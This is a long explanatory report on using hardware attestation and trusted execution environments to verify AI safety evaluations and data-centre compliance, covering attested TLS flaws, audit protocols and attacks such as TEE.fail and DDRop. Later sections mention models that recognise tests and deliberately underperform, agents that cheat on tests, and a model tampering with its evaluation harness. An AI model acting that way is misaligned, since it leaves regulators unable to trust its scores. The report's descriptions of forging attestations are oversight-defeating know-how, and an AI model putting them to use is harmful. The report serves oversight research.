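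The makers of Cocos AI accepted the finding. In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina write that an attacker must first break the TEE's isolation, but agree that their design "should not stake everything on a single assumption". They planned to tie the attestation report to the handshake keys, then look into attestation after the handshake. Edgeless Systems published an advisory for its product Contrast in July 2026. Privasys published several advisories in early September and moved to attestation after the handshake.

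The list of advisories that Sardar and colleagues compiled that month includes none from Meta. In July they had described Meta's binding as using only the client's TLS nonce. By September they had noted that an updated Meta specification combined an attestation nonce with the server's public key. That combination is one of the seven, and they still considered both Meta's system and Contrast vulnerable.

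The Trail of Bits audit missed the flaw. Miladinovic and colleagues point out that the auditors did not use formal methods, which analyze the protocol mathematically with tools such as ProVerif. ProVerif would not have replaced the code reading and machine testing that produced the auditors' high-severity findings. In its 2026 summary, Trail of Bits recommends tying attestations to a value derived from the handshake's record, and cites an IETF draft for attestation after the handshake as an example.

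The IETF has set up a working group, SEAT, to write a standard for attested TLS, and plans to involve researchers in formal analysis of the result. IETF's *SEAT Use Cases* (2026), a draft from June, lists cryptographically binding the attestation to the connection among the essential goals. One proposal performs attestation during the handshake and can repeat it later, while another performs it only after the handshake, when all the keys exist. Sardar, a co-author of the second proposal, argues that the first adds complexity for no benefit, because most uses need repeated attestation anyway. An earlier draft for attestation during the handshake was withdrawn in July 2026.

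If attestation happens after the connection opens, the client is connected before it knows what is at the other end. It can handle this by sending nothing sensitive until the check passes. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, instead recommends giving machines a shared secret only after they pass attestation, then using that secret to set up the connection. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells this approach, but is right that the flaw is in the protocol, not the chips. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes TLSLatch, which adds per-connection attestation to existing programs without changing them.

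In an evaluation with secret questions, the auditor might check a genuine report from the approved harness, with every hash correct, while the questions went to another machine that the laboratory controlled. The laboratory could then train its next model on the questions.

### Venice: a narrower promise than "private inference"

Private Processing had professional auditors, but users of smaller services often have to do the checking themselves. The programmer Juraj Bednar did so in August 2026 with Venice, a company that sells access to AI models. One of Venice's options encrypts prompts on the user's computer and decrypts them inside a TEE. Bednar's *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* follows the chain of attestations from the gateway that decrypts the prompt to the next machine. The gateway, run by another company, Phala, checked that machine's attestation and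 tied the connection to it.

Bednar also found several gaps:

- The gateway built its program at start-up, with the help of a stored cache, so the attestation did not identify the exact code that ran.
- Someone could have given an administrator remote access to the TEE, and the attestation would not have shown it.
- The measured settings permitted public logs and detailed error messages, which might expose parts of failed requests.
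- The gateway recorded the result of its check on the next machine, but a failed check did not block the request.
- The attestation covered neither the software that served the model nor the model's weights.

Bednar develops a program that connects users to Venice's encrypted service, so he has an interest in its success as well as its security. He concludes that the attestation proves less than the phrase "private inference" suggests, but is much better evidence than a promise not to keep logs. He also cites a dashboard by Andrew Miller that tests about twenty such services every day, and a separate report on Venice that he says confirms the attestation covers only parts of the system.

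Venice's logging settings were included in the measurement, unlike WhatsApp's environment variables, and anyone who read them could see that they allowed logs. A client that only compares hashes depends on someone's earlier review, as in Husain and Nguyen's experiment.

If the laboratory ran its benchmark on a service like this one, a regulator could learn something from the attestation about the gateway that received the questions, but not which model refused 492 of them. The regulator therefore has to decide what an attestation must prove before accepting one. For this benchmark, the attestation would have to identify the harness, its settings and the loaded weights, and link them all to the connection that carried the questions and replies.

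## Attestable Audits: safety benchmarks run inside protected hardware

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Cambridge protocol that would give regulators much of the evidence they need about a benchmark score and share that evidence with the model's users. It suits cases where the developer won't share the model's weights and the auditor won't share the benchmark questions. The approach is similar to attestable builds, which Hugenroth also worked on, but it runs a benchmark instead of compiling code.

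### Prepare, audit, serve

The protocol has three stages, each run in a fresh TEE. Before uploading anything, the other parties check the TEE's attestation and encrypt their files with the public key in the attestation.

1. **Prepare.** The developer uploads the full model. The TEE makes a quantized copy, which needs less memory, and hashes both versions. The hardware signs the two hashes, and the signed statement goes into the log. The developer gets the small model back. Everyone else learns that the small model came from the large one, but sees neither. Developers can skip this stage if the audit hardware can hold the full model.
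2. **Audit.** The developer uploads the model, and the auditor uploads test code and questions agreed with the regulator. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the measurements, and releases a single overall score. The log receives the score, a hash of the model and a hash of the test. The developer doesn't see the questions, and the auditor doesn't see the weights.
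3. **Serve.** The TEE downloads the earlier statements from the log. The developer loads the model, and the TEE shuts down if its hash is not the logged one. A user then sends an encrypted prompt and receives the reply with a signed record of the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the audit score. If the reply is dangerous, the user can show a regulator that an audited model wrote it. The operator sees neither the prompt nor the reply.

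According to the paper's text, the hardware's signature at the audit stage covers the score, but in the pseudocode it covers only the hashes of the model and the test, and the TEE publishes the score separately. If a laboratory followed the pseudocode, somebody could change 470 refusals to 492 before the score reached the log, and the signature would still be valid. Adding the score to the signed statement would fix this.

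A harder problem to fix is that the prepare stage lets a developer serve the full model based on the small model's score, because the two should behave similarly. The log shows that one model came from the other, but not that both refuse the same requests.

### The prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEEs, which had no access to a GPU. They tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters, quantized to 4 bits each. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (user messages, a few of which try to get around a model's safeguards). They also ran the same tests on ordinary processors and on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

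| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary processor, 4 cores | Ordinary processor, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries (XSum) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies (ToxicChat) | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

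"Attestable Audits" reports that its audits cost 21.7 times as much as running on a GPU, but that figure matches the relative cost of an ordinary 4-core CPU without the enclave. By the paper's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the difference comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU. The enclave was only 10% slower than four ordinary cores, but it needed a larger rented machine, which doubled the hourly price.

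If the 500 replies in the laboratory's benchmark averaged 200 tokens each, the enclave would take about 15 hours to generate them, and the GPU about eight minutes. But the enclave run would cost only $5.80, which is trivial for a safety audit. Memory was a more serious limit, since even this small model had to be quantized to fit.

The model scored better on the GPU than in the enclave, but the GPU run used 16 bits per parameter and a different input length limit, so the gap doesn't show that the enclave harmed the model. The three CPU set-ups all used the same 4-bit model, yet their MMLU scores differed by up to four percentage points. Schnabl and colleagues attribute this to randomness in how the model picks its words. An attestation can therefore identify exactly what ran, but the score could be a few points higher or lower if the same test were run again.

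### Protected GPUs

Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version on protected GPUs could cut the overhead to about fivefold. Later measurements are much lower but vary a lot. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that protection on a single NVIDIA H100 with Intel TDX reduced output by 17.7% for one model and 21.1% for another. OpenPcc lost less than 4% on similar hardware.

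*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) attributes much of the variation to how the software is configured. Asad and Grunseid ran the same workloads with and without protection on a server with eight B200 GPUs. Well-configured software lost 1% to 3% of its output, while standard software lost 30% to 40%. A 229-billion-parameter model spread over four GPUs lost about 1.5%, so an audit no longer has to use a small model.

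Protection slows the processor's instructions to the GPU, because each one crosses an encrypted channel and takes at least 12 microseconds longer, but it does not slow the GPU's arithmetic. Asad and Grunseid built a test program that sent 181 instructions for every step of text generation. Protection made each step take 2.41 times as long when the program sent the instructions one at a time, but only 1.04 times as long when it recorded the sequence and replayed it with a single instruction. The researchers, who work at Confidential.ai, did not measure how long attestation takes or test whether the protection is secure.

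Auditors who want to look inside a model can't use this shortcut as easily. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight protected H200 GPUs. The test used a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that copies out the model's internal activity as each layer runs. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report an overhead of 33% to 38%. By their breakdown, nearly all of this overhead came from turning off the recorded sequences, which the tool requires. McCann-Sayles and Verma, who work for Tinfoil, the supplier of the protected machines, think a redesigned tool could keep the recordings for layers that the auditor isn't examining.

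### A Google model and questions Google could not see

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that outside evaluators had tested one of its proprietary models with secret questions inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). As Isaac, Messing and Lum explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026), normally either the evaluators have to show the developer their questions or the developer has to give them the model's weights. Contracts and promises not to keep logs reduce the risk, but each side has to trust the other to honor them.

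Google, Anthropic and others had worked on this with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops PySyft, software for joint computations on private data. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK institute that used only public material. They tested GPT-2, a 2019 model, on five questions.

The 2026 pilot ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on an H100 in Google's cloud, with Intel TDX protecting the processor's memory. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with reserve questions from the AILuminate safety benchmark. No model had processed these questions before, and they covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test on harmful content in a Singaporean context.

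*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the pilot, explains how the two sides approve each other's code. Each side uploads its code to the TEE with the secret parts blacked out. Software checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out. The TEE runs the code only after both sides have agreed.

The pilot did not fully meet this standard. Limiting Gemini's proprietary software to approved functions would have required Google to rewrite too much of it, so AVERI's questions passed through some code that AVERI could not inspect, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also could not reproduce the operating system builds, because the builds need private signing keys as inputs.

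Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation. Trask and colleagues argue that a TEE protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. But here Google also owned the model and ran the cloud, so if it were dishonest, it might have been able to defeat the protection without Intel's help. The arrangement still protects well against accidental leaks of the questions into training data. Such leaks are common, and preventing them was one of the pilot's main aims.

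The pilot also proved less to the public than the Cambridge protocol. AVERI decrypted the replies and its staff assessed them, so the hardware did not attest to a score. The technical report gives no scores, and its figure of less than 5% overhead comes from an earlier NVIDIA article. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

*Attestable Audits* also suggests that if a model tampered with its own harness during a test, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. An ordinary attestation would not detect the tampering, because it covers only what the machine loaded. MITRE, an American research nonprofit, says in its draft *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* that continuous attestation of running systems "remains largely undefined".

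### TRACE: a standard record of what an agent did

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a proposed format for records of what AI agents do. The company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. On 25 August 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts many open-source projects, announced that it would take over governing the standard so that no single vendor controls it.

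The draft specification, TRACE (2026), includes an example record for an agent that processes payments. A single signed file contains:

- the model's name, version and a hash of its weights
- the measurement of the protected machine
- a hash of the policy the agent had to follow, and whether the software enforced it
- the number of times the agent used other software, and a hash of the transcript
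- the agent software's build provenance
- the verdict of the service that checked the attestation
- the address of the record's entry in a public log

A common format would let regulators check records from different companies with the same program. But a signature on the file doesn't make every field equally reliable. If an agent uses a model over the internet, the agent's machine doesn't have the weights to hash, so the hash has to come from the model's provider.

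TRACE could be adapted for evaluations, though the example has no fields for a set of questions or a score. Version 0.1 is a preview and may change in incompatible ways. The Linux Foundation cites nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems may account for many of them.

### Running the benchmark again

An auditor could instead check the laboratory's score by repeating the test. This doesn't require trust in a chip vendor, and the auditor can do it months later. However, the auditor needs access to the model, and its replies will probably differ from those in the original test.

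Language models often give different replies to the same prompt even when the user fixes every setting, including the seed for random choices. One cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice still gives 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. GPUs keep more digits, but the order still affects their results.

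The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and that GPU software divides up long sums differently for different batch sizes. Someone else's request can therefore slightly change the numbers behind a reply. This usually has no visible effect, but if two possible next words are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and with it the rest of the reply. The paper cites tests of hosted models in which the best and worst outcomes of supposedly identical runs differed by up to 70%.

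Batch-invariant software solves this by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but it can reduce a server's output by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when just one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable reply, output for the whole batch fell by 56%.

CoRun, built by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the faster software and fixes the batch size instead. It processes each prompt separately, then generates replies in batches, adding dummy entries when there are too few requests to fill one. On three large models, this produced 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant software. The researchers also ran 32 prompts per model, alone and in a batch of 32, and got identical replies. Those replies were at most eight tokens long, but a mathematical argument extends the result to longer ones if the underlying GPU operations behave as tested.

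The lost speed would hardly matter in an audit. At a 74% loss, the laboratory's eight-minute GPU run would take about half an hour. A bigger problem is that the auditor would have to copy the laboratory's whole set-up, because CoRun guarantees identical replies only on the same type of hardware, with the same software versions and number format, and with the model divided among GPUs in the same way.

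If replies were repeatable, the auditor could check the transcript by rerunning only a sample of the requests. Suppose the laboratory replaced 25 of the 500 replies with invented refusals, then logged a hash of the altered transcript. If the auditor reran 50 requests chosen at random, there would be a 93% chance of including at least one with an invented reply. The laboratory would have to explain any mismatch, and couldn't blame rounding as it could if replies varied between runs.

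The auditor could rerun the sample inside a TEE to keep the weights secret, but would then have to trust the chip vendor again. Reruns are most useful when the weights are public or the developer will give an auditor access to them.

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle remove the need for both reruns and trusted hardware, by letting a laboratory prove mathematically that a particular model gave a particular reply without revealing the weights. For large models, these proofs still require far too much computation. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that the fastest existing system takes up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Even if a single pass were enough to check each reply, the laboratory's 500 replies could take about five days, and leading models are much larger.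 A system designed for evaluations has handled only about 250,000 parameters. These proofs also check a version of the model with simplified arithmetic, not the calculation the GPU performed. For training, the paper cites an estimated 500,000-fold overhead. It proposes a design that might reduce this to less than 10% within about three years, but that figure is only a projection.

### What an attested score leaves open

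Even a perfect attestation of the laboratory's 492 refusals would not show that the benchmark measures safety. In the Cambridge experiments, Schnabl and colleagues also tested a 2-bit version of Llama, which was so degraded that it more often failed to give a usable answer on MMLU. It produced toxic replies to 10 of 500 prompts, compared with 12 for the 4-bit version and 11 for the 8-bit version. These differences are too small to mean much, but the benchmark clearly did not penalise the model for being degraded. A regulator still needs experts to judge what a good score shows about safety.

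An AI agent may also pass a test by cheating, for example by finding the answers instead of solving the problem. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, advises evaluators to actively look for this. The hardware would sign a score obtained by cheating like any other, so someone has to read the transcripts. The Cambridge protocol releases only a total score, which protects the questions but prevents this review unless the auditor arranges for more output.

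Missing runs are a smaller problem when the questions are secret. In the Cambridge protocol, the auditor has to send the questions to a fresh TEE for every audit, so the laboratory can't secretly repeat the test. But the operator could still block an unfavourable score before it reaches the log, since the protocol does not try to prevent interrupted connections. Logging each run before it begins would expose this, and the attestation that the TEE already publishes when it starts could serve as the log entry.

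The hardest problem is a model that behaves differently when its input looks like a test. Schnabl and colleagues cite research showing that models can deliberately underperform in evaluations. A matching hash proves that the deployed weights are the tested ones, but a model with those weights may still be able to recognise a test. The laboratory's model could refuse 492 dangerous requests because they look like benchmark questions, then answer similar requests from its users. Secret questions that resemble ordinary use make this less likely, but the attestation cannot show whether the model recognised them as a test.

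## From Foreshadow to DDRop: how protected hardware has been broken

An attestation is good evidence only if the processor keeps its signing key secret and measures software correctly. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly made Intel and AMD processors fail at one or the other. These failures are in the hardware and its firmware, unlike the attested TLS flaw, which did not compromise the chips.

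The table shows which of a TEE's three guarantees (secrecy, integrity and honest attestation) failed in six well-documented breaks. "Host control" means the attacker already controls the server's operating system or hypervisor, as every operator does. Prices are for parts only.

| Break | Products | Access and cost | What failed | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow, 2018 | Intel SGX | Software on the same machine | Secrecy, including attestation keys | Updates and new keys, then corrected chips |
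| BadRAM, 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP; a minor leak on Intel | Host control and access to a memory module; under $10 | Integrity and attestation | AMD firmware update |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Host control and brief physical access; under $50 | Secrecy and integrity | Out of scope, no fix |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Host control and physical access; under $1,000 | Secrecy, including attestation keys | Out of scope, no fix |
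| Fabricked, 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Host control only | Secrecy, integrity and attestation | AMD firmware update |
| DDRop, 2026 | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Host control and brief physical access; $159 | Integrity; on TDX also secrecy and attestation | Intel had already listed physical replay as unprotected |

### Foreshadow and the attestation key

SGX, Intel's early TEE, protects single programs called enclaves. Foreshadow, an attack that researchers at KU Leuven and several other universities published in August 2018, let other software on the machine read an enclave's secrets. To save time, a processor starts some instructions before it has checked whether they are allowed, and discards the results if they are not. The discarded work left traces in the cache, the processor's small, fast internal memory, and the researchers recovered data from those traces.

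The secrets they recovered included the key that Intel's own attestation enclave used to sign reports. To protect owners' privacy, Intel had designed these signatures so that a verifier could not tell which processor in a large group had made them. An attacker who stole a key from one machine could therefore sign false reports that looked just like those from uncompromised machines. Intel updated its processors' microcode (their lowest layer of firmware), replaced the attestation keys and removed the flaw from later chips.

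### Cheaper physical attacks

Several later attacks targeted the main memory, which sits on separate modules outside the processor. The processor encrypts what it stores there, but anyone who opens the server can reach the modules and their wiring. Researchers once estimated that the equipment to intercept data moving between the processor and memory cost about $170,000.

The BadRAM attack, published in December 2024, needed less than $10 of equipment, according to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*. The researchers made a memory module report a false size to the server. They could then fake AMD's attestation reports and insert backdoors into any virtual machine that SEV-SNP protected. On Intel's processors, the attack revealed patterns of memory writes but not the data itself, according to heise online's *BadRAM*. AMD released firmware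 that checks the memory configuration when the server starts.

Battering RAM got around that check. KU Leuven, which did the work with the University of Birmingham, says the hardware cost less than 50 euros. The device is an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. It behaves normally while the server starts, so the firmware finds nothing wrong, and begins to interfere later. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it affects systems with DDR4 memory, which is one generation older than the memory in the newest servers. AMD says in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it plans no fix for this kind of attack.

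In October 2025, TEE.fail extended physical attacks to DDR5, the current generation of memory. Its interposer read memory traffic without altering it. TDX and SEV-SNP produce the same encrypted result each time they write the same data to the same address, so someone who watches for long enough can work out some of the encrypted values. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, extracted cryptographic keys from both products. AMD had added a feature that stops the host's software from reading encrypted memory, but it did not stop the interposer from reading it.

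Some of the stolen keys were attestation keys from fully updated machines. Whoever has such a key can go on signing reports after removing the interposer.

### What TEE.fail meant for NVIDIA's GPUs

SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that the researchers undermined an NVIDIA GPU's attestation without extracting a key from the GPU. A GPU's report does not show which computer the GPU is attached to, so customers rely on the processor's report to verify the software that checks this.

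Someone with a stolen processor key can sign a report for an unprotected virtual machine and present it with a genuine GPU's report. Both signatures are valid, but the model may be running where the operator can read and change everything. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

WhatsApp's Private Processing, OpenPcc and Google's test of Gemini with secret questions all combine NVIDIA GPUs with another vendor's processors. Requiring reports from both vendors makes forgery harder only if the second report does not depend on the first.

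### The missing guarantee of freshness

Encryption hides the contents of memory but does not show whether they are current. Suppose the harness has counted seven harmful replies and stored that number in encrypted memory. After the eighth reply, the processor sends the new count, but the memory module never records it. When the processor next reads the count, it gets the old encrypted value, which decrypts without error to seven. A freshness guarantee would let the processor detect this, but neither TDX nor SEV-SNP has one against physical attackers.

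The original SGX protected against replay, which means passing off old data as new. It kept a tree of hashes over the protected memory, much like a transparency log's Merkle tree, with the root inside the processor. Every write changed the root, so old data no longer matched. But *SecScale* (2024), which proposes a new server design, reports that Intel had difficulty extending this protection beyond 256 megabytes because the hardware costs outweighed the benefits. Intel's and AMD's later products cover far more memory but lack replay protection.

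If each node of the tree covers eight nodes below it and takes up as much space as one block of data, the tree adds about a seventh to the memory it protects. That is about 37 megabytes for 256 megabytes of data and 146 gigabytes for a terabyte. A processor can keep much of the small tree in its cache, but it would have to fetch most of the large one from main memory, so a single read could require several additional reads.

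Intel (2026) acknowledges the gap in *Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing*, a technical paper revised in April 2026 that describes what TDX and SGX protect against in each of two modes.

| Threat | Logical integrity (TDX's default mode) | Cryptographic integrity (optional) |
|---|---|---|
| Software reads, changes or replays memory | Protected | Protected |
| A physical attacker reads memory | Partly protected | Partly protected |
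| A physical attacker changes memory | Not protected | Partly protected |
| A physical attacker replays old memory | Not protected | Not protected |

The optional mode stores a short check value with each block of memory. If somebody changes the block, the value no longer matches. This mode does not detect replay, because an old block restored together with its old check value still matches. The check values also take up space that the memory would otherwise use to correct errors, which makes the server less reliable and gives operators a reason to leave the mode off.

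### DDRop

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) exploited the freshness gap to attack current servers. Its interposer drops chosen writes to DDR5 memory, so the processor keeps reading the old data. The researchers work at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, and include Jo Van Bulck, who had also worked on Foreshadow and Battering RAM.

An attacker needs control of the server's software and one brief visit to install DDRop's interposer board. The rest of the attack runs in software and doesn't require a bug in the protected virtual machine. The board is compact and runs at full speed, so it is harder to notice than earlier DDR5 interposers, which were bulky and slowed the memory down. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers say DDRop is the first attack to break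 the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read its data.

The researchers demonstrated three results on TDX:

- They read and changed the memory of another customer's protected virtual machine. This worked only in the default mode.
- They switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory unencrypted and then restored the original state. The victim's attestation showed no change. This also worked only in the default mode.
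- They started a virtual machine of their own and replaced its launch measurement with that of a trusted program. The machine then passed remote attestation as if it were running that program. This worked in both modes.

The first two results are alarming for a hospital that rents a protected machine, and the optional mode would help. The third is worse for oversight. The laboratory in the benchmark example starts the virtual machine that runs the harness, so it does not need to break into anyone else's. With DDRop it could run a doctored harness and present the measurement of version 2.1. The processor would sign the report with its genuine key, so the signature, the certificates and the nonce would all pass the outsider's checks.

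The attack also affects SEV-SNP, which has the same gap in freshness protection, but De Meulemeester and colleagues report forging attestations only on TDX. They informed Intel and AMD before publication.

DDRop gives an operator less freedom than a stolen attestation key would. It requires a board inside the particular server that produces the false measurement, so an inspector who opened that server at the right time could find the board, whereas a stolen key would leave nothing to find.

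### Attacks that need only software

Researchers also broke AMD's protection in 2026 without touching the hardware. The Fabricked attack, presented at the USENIX Security conference, exploits the way AMD's processors set up the paths to memory when a server starts. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack succeeds every time, giving a malicious host full access to a protected virtual machine's memory and allowing it to forge attestation reports.

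AMD had already released firmware updates in November and December 2025, according to its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*. But in September, *Mior* (2026) described another software-only attack on the same part of the processor. It too lets the host read and change protected memory or forge valid attestation reports.

A lack of freshness can also cause problems without an interposer. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes a report that a host-controlled setting can make the company's security processor read out-of-date memory, so that a virtual machine's latest changes are lost.

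Other results from 2026 mainly affect secrecy. *SKYFALL* shows that privileged software can recover data from protected virtual machines through AMD's processor cache. TDXRay, by researchers at the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google, infers sensitive data from how a program in a TDX machine uses memory. Intel replies in its own *TDXRay* (2026) that programmers can prevent this by following its guidance for writing protected software. Such a leak could expose an evaluation's secret questions but would not by itself change the score.

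Intel has had firmware faults as well, and in February 2026 it released updates for several in the TDX module, the trusted firmware that manages protected virtual machines (Intel, 2026). One of these faults could have let a hypervisor gain privileges it should not have. That month Google published *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), a review it carried out with Intel during 2025. Live migration moves a running virtual machine from one server to another. Each such feature adds firmware, and a mistake in that firmware could undermine attestation.

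### When the suspect owns the building

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintains its earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, for the same reason.

Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that people with physical access are the attackers secure enclaves are meant to stop. De Meulemeester and colleagues make a similar point about confidential computing, which vendors sell as protection even from the cloud provider. They point out that a technician could install a device during a shift, somebody could plant one before delivery, or the police could compel the provider to let them in.

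The vendors' position is still reasonable for most tenants of a large cloud company. An outside attacker would have to take over the host's software and also get past guards, cameras and locked cages to reach the right server. The company has little reason to attack its own customers and would lose a lot of business if one of them found an interposer. A hospital that rents a server there mostly needs protection from remote hackers and curious administrators, which TEEs provide once the firmware is up to date.

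Requiring physical access is a weak protection when the laboratory under oversight runs its own data centre, because it can reach every machine and take as long as it likes. The parts for DDRop are also inexpensive.

The same concern applies to the Gemini test, which ran in Google's own cloud. Intel claims only partial secrecy against someone with physical access, so the evaluators also relied on Google to control its staff. Gloria Z, who finds TEEs promising for AI governance, thinks the biggest problem is that the hardware is hard to audit.

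Vendors decide which attacks are out of scope partly on commercial grounds. AMD says in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* that an attack required physical access and fell outside its threat model, but that it released a fix anyway as an extra layer of defence. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is building protection into the back of its silicon. The report apparently concerns Versal, a line of programmable chips, and not the server processors that run protected virtual machines. Still, a vendor that can make one kind of chip harder to tamper with could probably do more to protect another if enough customers asked.

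### How verifiers reject outdated firmware

If an update can fix a flaw, verifiers need a way to refuse machines that have not installed it. *Platform Security Guidance* describes Intel's process for this, called trusted computing base (TCB) Recovery. AMD has a similar process.

1. The vendor releases corrected firmware with a higher security version number.
2. Computer makers adapt the update to their products, and operators install it.
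3. The vendor publishes the lowest version that verifiers should accept.
4. The updated machine signs its attestations with a key tied to the new version, which the vendor certifies.
5. The verifier compares the version in the report and certificate with the minimum and rejects anything lower.

For the routing flaw behind Fabricked, AMD lists a minimum version for each processor family. Servers with EPYC 9004 processors, for example, must report at least version 28, which AMD writes as 1C in hexadecimal.

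The certificate is important because compromised firmware could report a higher version number, a weakness that auditors found in WhatsApp's Private Processing. AMD's processors derive the signing key from the firmware version and a secret in the chip, so old firmware cannot produce the key for a newer version.

Verifiers also have to decide how long to give operators to install an update. A strict rule could shut down an evaluation service on the day of a security bulletin, because the operator has to wait for the computer maker's version of the firmware. A lenient rule gives a dishonest operator weeks when it knows about the flaw and its reports still pass. The OpenPcc prototype is lenient and accepts out-of-date processors.

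### What an update cannot repair

AMD could fix BadRAM and Fabricked with firmware because both depended on mistakes in how a server sets up its memory. TEE.fail, Battering RAM and DDRop exploit the design of the memory encryption. Firmware may be able to block particular attacks that rely on the lack of freshness checks, but adding those checks will probably require new processors.

To mitigate TEE.fail, Intel suggests that programmers add random values to sensitive data and change them at every write, so that the same information no longer looks the same in memory. This uses more memory, and programmers would have to do it for each secret. It also does not help against DDRop, which works without deciphering the data.

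Version checks do not help against physical attacks. TEE.fail and DDRop worked on fully updated machines, whose attestation reports would meet any minimum version requirement. A vendor can revoke the certificate of a processor whose key has leaked, but only after someone discovers the leak, and an operator who extracted the key from its own server is unlikely to report it.

Updates also cannot restore confidence in old results. Suppose the laboratory attested its score of 492 refusals in October 2025, on an AMD server without the later fix for Fabricked. The signature is still valid, and the laboratory may have run the test honestly. But it controlled the host, so a regulator who learned of Fabricked in 2026 could no longer rule out a forged report.

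The regulator could at least identify the affected results if the evaluation log recorded the processor model and firmware version of every run. It could then ask the laboratory to repeat the benchmark on a corrected machine, provided someone had kept the weights, the harness and the questions.

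## AI data centres under an agreement: trusting the chip vendor

Suppose several governments agree that nobody may train an AI model above a certain size, and that large data centres may run only the work they declare. Each data centre would have to convince foreign inspectors that it was complying, without showing them its model weights or its customers' messages. Attestation looks suited to this because it can show which software a machine loaded without revealing the data. But this is also the hardest use anyone has proposed for it, because the suspect may be a state that has access to the building and influence over the company that made the chips.

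Gloria Z analysed this case in June 2026 during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has proposed a treaty to restrict advanced AI. The analysis does not necessarily represent MIRI's views. It starts from the way countries declare nuclear sites and materials to the International Atomic Energy Agency. A data centre would declare each job in a log, with the time and hashes of the model, the input and the output. Inspectors would then have to establish three things:

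- **Accuracy:** the declared jobs happened as described, with the named model and the stated amount of computing.
- **Policy adherence:** the jobs were allowed, for example because they used an approved model with its safety filters switched on.
- **Completeness:** the log leaves out no significant amount of computing, whether on known chips or on chips that nobody declared.

Attestation can provide much of the evidence for accuracy and policy adherence. If outsiders have reviewed the serving software, and that software filters and logs every request, a valid measurement ties the log to the reviewed program. This assumes sound hardware, which physical attacks like DDRop put in doubt. Completeness would be a problem even with perfect hardware.

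### The missing 1%

An attestation covers one protected machine, not whatever else the operator runs beside it. Every GPU in a data centre could therefore supply valid reports, and the declared jobs could appear to take up all its time, while some of its computing was used for other work.

Gloria Z illustrates how much this matters with the example of a data centre that has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second, and does not declare 1% of its computing.

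- The whole site performs 10,000 × 10^15 = 10^19 operations a second.
- The undeclared 1% is 10^17 operations a second.
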